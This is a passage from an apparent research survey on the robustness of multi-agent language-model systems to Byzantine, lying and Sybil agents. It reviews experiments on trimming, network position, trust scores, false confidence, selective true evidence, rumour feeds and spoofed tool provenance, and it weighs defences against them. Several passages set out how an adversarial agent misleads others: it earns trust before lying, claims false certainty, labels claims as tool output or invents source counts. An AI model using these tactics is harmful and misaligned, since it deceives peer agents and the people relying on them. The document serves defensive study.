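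LeBlanc and colleagues therefore defined a stricter property. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. The two groups of four fail this test for any r above 1. Suppose no honest agent has more than F Byzantine neighbours, and each Byzantine agent sends everyone the same value. Trimmed averaging then brings the honest agents together if the network is (2F + 1)-robust. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, use a related fact that helps to explain this number. Removing k incoming links from every agent lowers robustness by at most k. Trimming can remove 2F links per agent, which leaves the network 1-robust, so information can still spread from at least one agent to everyone else.

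Trimming can also protect agents that keep learning from new evidence. Su and Vaidya showed that honest agents in non-Bayesian social learning can still identify the truth despite Byzantine neighbours, if the network and the evidence contain enough redundancy. Mitra, Richards and Sundaram later proposed a simple rule. For each possible answer, an agent discards the F highest and F lowest of its neighbours' beliefs. It then adopts the lowest remaining belief, or the belief its own signals support if that is lower, and rescales its beliefs to sum to one.

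Taking the lowest belief spreads knowledge quickly, since one agent that can rule out an answer convinces its neighbours. Trimming stops F liars from ruling out the truth, because at least F + 1 neighbours now have to reject an answer before the agent does, and at least one of them must be honest. Correct rejections need the same support, so to be sure of ruling out a false answer that its own signals can't exclude, an agent needs about 2F + 1 neighbours that can reject it. A group in which each agent holds a unique fact, as in the hidden-profile tests, lacks that redundancy.

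### Agreement among language models

These theorems show that a suitable procedure exists, but language models may not follow it. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 Qwen agents to settle on one of the numbers they had started with. No agent lied or had a reason to prefer one number over another, yet only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded within 50 rounds. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Mentioning in the prompt that malicious agents might exist cut the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

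Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to eight honest ones. Success fell, mostly because the honest agents ran out of time. They rarely stopped on an invalid result. The attackers had to send everyone the same message and could not forge identities, so these results don't cover full Byzantine behaviour.

Anand and Pappas tested whether trimming would help. Fifteen honest agents, all running a small Llama model, had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. By the 3B + 1 rule, a good procedure could cope with up to seven Byzantine agents. With two Byzantine agents and no trimming, the honest agents agreed in 80%, 10% and 0% of runs at three temperature settings (temperature controls how random a model's output is). When a program removed the two highest and two lowest numbers before the agents saw them, they agreed in every run. Each setting had only ten runs,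 but at the two higher temperatures the difference is too large to be chance.

Trimming also worked when the program was set for six attackers and there were actually four, two or none, so a designer may need only an upper limit on the number of attackers. It kept working with more than seven attackers. This is consistent with the theorem, which implies only that some attack would succeed. The attackers in the experiment had not been told about trimming, and they proposed values towards the ends of the range, which trimming removes. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker who proposed values inside the honest range could get past it.

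### Sybil identities

All these limits depend on the number of agents, so they fail if one party can register as many agents as it likes. Under the 3B + 1 rule, nine honest agents can tolerate up to four Byzantine ones, so a party that controls one agent needs only four more identities to exceed the limit. By sending more reports, the same party could also outnumber the honest reports in a median or get around a cap on each report.

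Douceur described this problem in 2002 and called it the Sybil attack. He showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as all parties having similar computing resources. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that uses three identities to report good dealings with a fourth, which then looks trustworthy.

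Reputation systems limit the influence of false identities by giving newcomers little weight. In the scheme that *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes for shared knowledge bases, m false identities add at most about m times a newcomer's minimum weight, unless they contribute work that honest reviewers approve. Their total weight still grows with their number. If a newcomer has a hundredth of an established agent's weight, a hundred newcomers match one established agent. *Deliberative Curation* notes that a program can create thousands of agents at almost no cost, and therefore calls for further measures, such as limits on how fast identities can register.

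Digital signatures solve only part of this problem. A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key sent exactly this message. In the chain A–B–C, C's signature would stop B from altering C's report, although B could still drop it. But the signature doesn't show that the report is true, and one party with ten keys can produce ten signatures. Even if someone has checked that the keys belong to ten different parties, all ten may have read the same memo. Bara's results on shared sources would then apply, even though all ten are honest.

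### Where the liar sits

In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had six GPT-4o-mini agents, one of them a liar, exchange answers for ten rounds. The table gives the accuracy of the five honest agents before they read any messages and after the last round. The paper's centrality figures imply the liar's position in each network.

| Network | Liar's position | Facts (%) | Commonsense (%) | School mathematics (%) |
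|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | one end | 93.5 → 84.2 | 64.9 → 65.4 | 86.6 → 83.7 |
| Ring | any | 93.9 → 78.2 | 63.9 → 61.4 | 87.1 → 83.9 |
| Tree | root | 93.9 → 75.0 | 63.2 → 57.5 | 87.6 → 83.0 |
| Star | hub | 95.0 → 66.8 | 64.1 → 53.5 | 86.7 → 84.8 |
| Fully linked | any | 94.1 → 80.4 | 63.6 → 58.3 | 87.1 → 85.8 |

The lie did the most damage on plain facts and the least on mathematics, perhaps because an agent can check a calculation for itself. The results don't clearly support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that networks with more links are more vulnerable. The fully linked network, which has the most links, did better on facts than every network except the chain, and did best of all on mathematics. The star did badly with the liar at its hub, and the chain did well with the liar at one end, where it had only one neighbour. The "star" also had links between its outer agents, so it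 wasn't a pure test of that shape. More links did hurt when there were more liars. With five, the fully linked network's accuracy on mathematics fell to 44%.

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, tested position directly. They start from the Friedkin–Johnsen model with one attacker that never changes its opinion. Let ψ be the weight that an honest agent's final belief gives to its neighbours, with the rest going to its own opening belief. If the attacker is the hub of a star, the other agents hear only the attacker, so it determines a share ψ of each of their beliefs. Its share of the average belief of all N agents, itself included, is

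1/N + ψ(N − 1)/N

With six agents and ψ at 0.5, the model gives an attacker at the hub of a star a share of 0.58. The share is 0.31 in a fully linked network where each honest agent gives the attacker a fifth of its attention, and 0.23 at the edge of a star whose hub divides its attention equally. As the group grows, the shares from these last two positions shrink towards zero, but the hub's share never falls below ψ. If honest agents have no attachment to their opening beliefs (ψ = 1), a single stubborn agent in any position eventually brings all the others to its own belief.

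The experiments used six language models, groups of six agents and 200 questions about common sense or choosing a software tool. The attacker was an agent prompted to defend a wrong answer for ten rounds. Abedini and colleagues measured how often honest agents switched from the right answer to a wrong one, on questions that the group got right without an attacker. The rate was 0.65 with the attacker at the hub of a star, 0.33 in a fully linked group and 0.24 with the attacker at the edge of a star, which is the order the model predicts.

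They also report that, when fitted to the earlier rounds, the model explains 77% to 97% of the variation in the agents' stated beliefs in the last three. This is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest, because the beliefs usually settle within ten rounds and settled beliefs are easy to predict. Pokharel and Dantu found a much worse fit when they predicted round-by-round changes in runs that were not used to fit the model.

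The hub result matters in practice because many systems route everything through an orchestrator. If an attacker controls the orchestrator, adding honest agents does little to reduce its influence.

### Trust that an attacker can earn

Abedini and colleagues also tried giving agents trust scores. The operator scored every agent on ten questions with known answers and attached the score to that agent's messages. The prompt told recipients to follow trusted agents rather than a simple majority. The table shows the share of honest agents that the attacker misled.

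| | Ministral-3-14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Scores from ten questions | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Same scores, attacker honest during the ten questions | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Same attacker, scores updated later | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Trust scores worked well against an attacker that lied from the start, but they were much worse than no scores at all against one that first earned a good score, because all the agents were prompted to follow it. Checking a random fifth of later answers repaired much of the damage, but three of the five models remained more vulnerable than they had been without trust scores. The method also requires a steady supply of questions whose answers the operator already knows.

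### Six faulty agents out of seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that groups of seven language models reached the right answer with six Byzantine agents, where the classical limit is two. In the paper's method, an agent first adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence, however few agents support it.

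In one version, agents state their own confidence, and in another, a small classifier estimates it from the model's internal activity. With the classifier, the group chose the right answer every time in every network tested. With stated confidence, it chose the right answer on 90% to 100% of school mathematics questions, but only 20% to 40% of questions about whether a request was safe to answer.

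The main text describes the six "Byzantine" agents as weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside the stronger GPT-4o-mini. They answered as well as they could. In the mathematics test where agents stated their confidence and the network was fully connected, the seven agents' average accuracy was 70% before they exchanged any messages. Even if the one strong agent was always right, the six "malicious" agents must have averaged at least 65%.

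In the tests with the classifier, average accuracy started at exactly one in seven. Zheng and colleagues chose ten questions per task on which the stronger model did well and the weaker one did badly, so any rule that identified the stronger model would have scored 100%. The classifier also needs access to genuine data on each agent's internal activity, which an adversary running its own agent would have no reason to provide.

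The result is therefore consistent with the classical limit, which covers every message that faulty agents could send and assumes that nobody can independently tell who is right. Zheng and colleagues tested agents that made honest mistakes, and they assumed that confidence reliably indicated correctness. Under those assumptions, a group can tolerate any number of faulty agents as long as one good agent remains and reports the highest confidence.

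Lee and colleagues dropped the assumption that agents report their confidence honestly. They used seven agents: four strong, two weaker but honest, and one that gave poor answers while claiming a confidence of 1.0. The test on HMMT-25, a mathematics competition, instead used four strong agents and three liars. They compared the confidence-weighted vote with their own method, in which recipients ignore stated confidence and score each answer themselves. Each agent then discards up to three of the answers it scores below its own and revises its answer using the rest. The table gives the average accuracy of all seven agents, including liars, before and after six rounds in a fully linked network.

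| Test | Confidence-weighted vote (%) | Recipients score the answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, 30 questions | 69.0 → 14.3 | 69.5 → 69.5 |
| Mathematics, 100 problems | 52.7 → 42.3 | 53.7 → 54.1 |
| MATH-500 | 56.6 → 45.5 | 55.7 → 62.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 61.9 → 0.0 | 61.4 → 58.6 |
| HMMT-25, three liars | 57.1 → 5.7 | 57.1 → 53.3 |

One false claim of certainty was enough to ruin the vote because the sender decided how much its own message counted. A single report of 0.999 can overturn a sum of log-odds for the same reason.

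Scoring by recipients limited the damage, but it didn't always make communication worthwhile. On HMMT-25, the accuracy of the strong agents, which ran GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 100% on their own to 93% after the exchange. On MATH-500, where the agents were small open-weight models, accuracy rose from 68% to 72% for the strong agents and from 42% to 55% for the weak ones. The method needs 91 model calls per question for seven agents and six rounds.

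The theoretical guarantee is also modest. If no agent has more than three Byzantine neighbours, every answer that a reliable agent keeps will score at least as high as the worst-scoring answer from a reliable agent. But the recipient does the scoring, so the guarantee depends on its judgement. An overconfident recipient may reject correct answers because they differ from its own, and any recipient will accept a false answer if it can't see what is wrong with it.

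## Misleading agents with true statements and claimed sources

Even if recipients could identify and reject every false statement, a sender could still mislead them by choosing which true statements to send.

### Five heads out of ten

A coin lands heads 70% of the time if the answer is yes and 30% if it is no, and the prior is 50:50. A sender tosses it ten times and gets five heads and five tails. The exact posterior is 0.50, because each tail cancels a head. But the sender reports only the five heads. A recipient that treats them as a random sample of the tosses adds 0.847 to its log-odds for each head and ends up with a posterior of 0.986.

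Fact-checking can't catch this, because all five reports are true. Removing copies doesn't help either, since each report describes a separate toss.

The recipient wrongly gives each head a likelihood ratio of 7/3. That ratio is right for a toss the recipient would have seen whichever way it landed, but this sender never reports tails. The right belief depends on how the sender chooses what to report. If the recipient knows there were ten tosses and that the sender reports every head and no tails, it can infer the five tails and return to 0.50.

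If the sender instead shows exactly five heads whenever it has at least five, the strength of this evidence depends on how many tosses the sender had to choose from.

| Tosses made | Chance of at least five heads if yes | Chance of at least five heads if no | Belief that the five heads justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.168 | 0.002 | 0.986 |
| 10 | 0.953 | 0.150 | 0.864 |
| 20 | over 0.999 | 0.762 | 0.567 |
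| 100 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 0.500 |

A sender with 100 tosses can almost always find five heads, whatever the answer is, so showing them proves nothing. The recipient sees the same five true reports in every row. An agent can also filter evidence this way without meaning to mislead anyone, for example by searching only for signs that a firm will default.

### Rumours built from true posts

A recipient of news reports may also infer a connection between two true statements that neither one makes. Hu and colleagues tested this with a dataset of Twitter posts about six public events from 2014 and 2015, including the siege of a Sydney café and the Germanwings crash. For each of 1,090 rumours that the dataset labelled false or unverified, GPT-4.1-mini selected factual material about the same event and arranged it into a short feed that made the rumour plausible without stating it as fact.

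An agent read the feed without knowing the rumour and reported its own conclusion and confidence. The researchers then asked it whether the feed supported the rumour. They ran this test five times for each rumour and model. In the Sydney example, the feed included a count of 13 people alongside reports about hostages, and the agent concluded that there were 13 hostages, although nothing in the feed established that the people counted were the hostages.

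Acceptance rates ranged from 42.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku. The other twelve models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and small Qwen and DeepSeek models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the newest of the fourteen and was misled least often, so these rates may overstate the problem for the strongest current models.

The feeds caused most of the acceptance. In a further check on 158 rumours, three small models accepted them 57%, 60% and 89% of the time with the feeds, but at most 5.5% of the time when the same prompt contained no evidence.

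Accepting a rumour was not always clearly an error, though. Some rumours were unverified and might have been true, and the agents had to answer true or false even if they thought the evidence was insufficient. Some material also came close to stating the rumour. For example, one rumour was that the suspect in the Ottawa shooting had converted to Islam, and a draft about the shooting said that reports had mentioned a conversion.

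Voting removed few of the errors. Majority votes of the five runs accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of rumours, depending on the model family, compared with average individual rates of between 65% and 77%. All five runs read the same feed, so they saw the same selection of evidence. Voting would not have been safe here even if the errors had been independent, because five independent voters who each accept a rumour 70% of the time would accept it by majority 84% of the time.

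A separate judge then received the original feed and the five agents' conclusions, reasons and confidence, but still accepted 57.7% to 69.5% of the rumours. Seeing the original feed was little help because the feed was itself the misleading selection. The judge was also a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, which had accepted 76.8% of the rumours as an ordinary agent.

The researchers usually could not trace the false belief to one post. In a separate set of 223 feeds, they removed the post that most increased a model's belief when shown alone. This reversed the model's acceptance in 15.5% of the feeds on average, compared with 4.8% when they removed another post at random. Adding the influential post to ordinary reporting on the same event had no consistent effect on belief. The false belief therefore depended on the combination of posts, which checking one post at a time would miss.

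### From one feed to a population

Hu and colleagues also propose that coordinated agents could steer what a whole population believes, which they call cognition-based collusion. One party would publish the true posts from several accounts it controls. Honest agents would draw the unsupported conclusion and repeat it in good faith, and later readers would mistake the repetition for corroboration. There is some evidence for the last step from psychology experiments published in 2007, which found that people may think an opinion is widespread because one person keeps repeating it.

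The simulations tested only the beginning of this process. The researchers attached invented publisher names to the posts but created no live accounts. The reported results stop after one vote or one judge's decision, so they do not show how far a rumour would spread from agent to agent or how many people would believe it.

The agents also saw only the misleading feed. On a public platform they would probably see other posts, and some might contradict the rumour. That could matter a great deal, because even the most influential posts had no consistent effect when mixed with ordinary reports. However, that test added only one post at a time. The experiments are good evidence that someone who controls everything an agent reads can mislead it with true statements. Whether a few coordinated accounts could do the same to a population remains untested.

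### Claims about where an answer came from

A sender can also make a statement more persuasive by claiming a reliable source for it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* tested this by giving nine open-weight models arithmetic problems along with a user's proposed answer. For example, the user might propose 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. All nine models accepted wrong answers more often when the user introduced them with "my calculator showed" than with "I believe", even though nothing proved that anyone had used a calculator. The median difference was about 18 percentage points.

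Agent software labels each message as coming from a user, a tool or the model itself. All nine models accepted the same wrong numbers more often when the numbers were labeled as coming from a tool, whatever the tool was called.

In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) found a similar effect with arguments. They gave a small Llama model 400 humanities questions that it could answer on its own, each with three arguments for a wrong answer. The model had to answer immediately, and they used its internal activity to judge whether it had moved closer to the wrong answer than to the right one. This happened on 75.75% of questions when the arguments were in a user's message, but on about 98% when they appeared as a tool's output or the model's own earlier messages. When the arguments were deliberately close to nonsense, the rate fell to 30.25% in a user's message but was 99.75% in a tool's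 output.

The extra weight varies, so a designer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that some models gave tool messages less weight than user messages on tasks other than arithmetic, as Llama-3.3-70B did on a task with DNA sequences.

A model can't tell a real tool from a dishonest user by reading more carefully if both could have written the same text. Anyone who can write such text gains whatever extra weight the model gives to tools. Proof of origin has to come from outside the text, for example from a digital signature that a separate program checks before the model reads the message.

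### Agreement, repetition and order

A sender can also claim that others agree. Kumarappan and Mujoo removed the names from their three arguments and varied only the closing line. All three arguments favoured the same wrong answer and were already visible, so a line that merely counted them added no information.

| Closing line | Questions on which the model moved to the wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|
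| No claim of agreement | 35.75 |
| Another AI model gave this answer | 40.25 |
| 4 out of 3 sources gave it | 54.50 |
| 100 out of 100 sources gave it | 64.75 |
| 2 out of 3 sources gave it | 66.00 |
| 3 out of 3 sources gave it | 82.25 |

The count that matched the visible arguments had a much larger effect than "100 out of 100". Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that the model responds to how plausible the count is, but plausibility can't be the whole explanation, because even the impossible "4 out of 3" raised the rate by almost 19 points. With no arguments, just a statement that the wrong answer was correct, the rate reached 64%. These results come from one small model with no time to reason, so they may not apply to larger ones.

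Separate messages that agree have a different effect. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, a message changes a model's belief in the proposed answer roughly as follows:

log-odds after = w × log-odds before + strength of the message

Exact updating requires w to be 1. On arithmetic problems, the nine models had w between 0.20 and 0.65, so they discounted their existing beliefs with each new message.

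With w below 1, the order of the messages matters. Suppose w is 0.4, a model starts at 50:50, and two messages of strength 3 support opposite answers. Exact updating would return the model to 50:50 in either order. But with w at 0.4, the first message moves the log-odds for its answer to 3, and the second moves them to 0.4 × 3 − 3 = −1.8. The model then gives the first message's answer a probability of 0.14. If the order were reversed, it would give that same answer 0.86. When the researchers tested pairs of messages in both orders, the later one counted for more. The measured effect was between 0.08 and 0.44 for each unit of difference in strength, compared with 0.6 in this example.

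Discounting also means that a second message adds less when it agrees with the first. The reduction was 39% to 71% of the first message's effect. The models largely ignored exact repeats, which is the right response to a copy. But a message that proposed the same number and was presented differently still added weight, whether or not it had a separate source. Other models may handle repeats worse, as Claude Haiku 5.5 did in tests by Shao and colleagues.

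### What each defence misses

Authenticated provenance prevents a sender from falsely claiming the authority of a tool or a colleague. It doesn't reveal selective reporting, because all five heads in the coin example could come with valid proof of origin. It also can't detect mistakes made by a genuine tool.

Links to the original evidence let a recipient check whether a source stated a conclusion or an agent inferred it. Hu and colleagues built a monitor that makes a similar check. A language model labels each post by whether it would establish a claim by itself, only suggest it, count against it or be irrelevant to it. The monitor raises an alarm if the posts strongly promote a claim that none of them establishes.

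The alarm went off for 91.1% of the misleading feeds and 4.4% of feeds that listed ordinary posts in chronological order. But the researchers also built feeds around 80 claims labelled true, using the same procedure as for the rumours. In 61% of these feeds, the monitor found no post that established the claim. The monitor can't combine posts, so it would miss, for example, that two altitude readings together show a plane descending rapidly.

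Warning agents about the alarm and allowing them to answer "uncertain" raised the accuracy of four models by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. The highest accuracy was 76.8%, but an agent that never accepted a claim would have scored 66.4%, because 158 of the 238 claims were rumours. Part of the gain may therefore come from general caution. Even a perfect monitor of this kind would examine only the evidence that the sender supplied.

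Checking a proposed solution helps only if the result determines whether the solution is used. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* gave models logic problems whose solutions are easy to check. Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid solution when it had to judge them separately, but adopted all of them when it encountered them while solving the problem. A system that relies on such checks should therefore have a program discard rejected solutions so that the model can't use them.

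Independent sampling counters selective reporting. If the recipient chooses five of the ten tosses at random, it has a 1 in 252 chance of seeing five heads. Running five agents on the same feed is not independent sampling. Random sampling requires access to the full record, and it cannot reveal that someone filtered the record beforehand or that every source in it repeats the same error.

A recipient without such access can ask what was left out. In the coin example, it would ask how many tosses there were and how the others landed, and an honest reply would bring its belief back to 0.50. A sender that hides evidence may also lie about the total, although a log that records each toss as it happens would make this harder. The recipient must also know what kind of evidence could be missing. Assuming that every unreported toss was a tail would ensure that a sender gains nothing by hiding tails,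 but it would also penalise an honest sender that had lost five of its ten results at random. If the five surviving results were all heads, they would justify a belief of 0.986, but the recipient would stay at 0.50. The agents that read the misleading feeds could not request more evidence, so those experiments don't show whether they would have asked the right questions.

Someone with the same record but the opposite interest might volunteer the missing evidence, in this case the five tails. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that replacing one of the three wrong arguments with a correct one reduced the rate of wrong answers from 75.75% to 5.25% when the arguments appeared in a user's message, and from 97.75% to 44.25% when they appeared in a tool's output. A dissenter that gave the right answer without reasons achieved most of this reduction.

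A written warning was less dependable. Telling the model to be sceptical of claims about what other models or sources had said cut the rate from 75.75% to 10.75% for the three named arguments. When the prompt stated the wrong answer without mentioning a source, the warning cut the rate only from 64% to 50.25%.

The dissenter had an advantage in these tests because the researchers used only questions that the model could already answer. A dissenter may help much less when the model has no relevant knowledge of its own, and it cannot supply omitted evidence that it has never seen.
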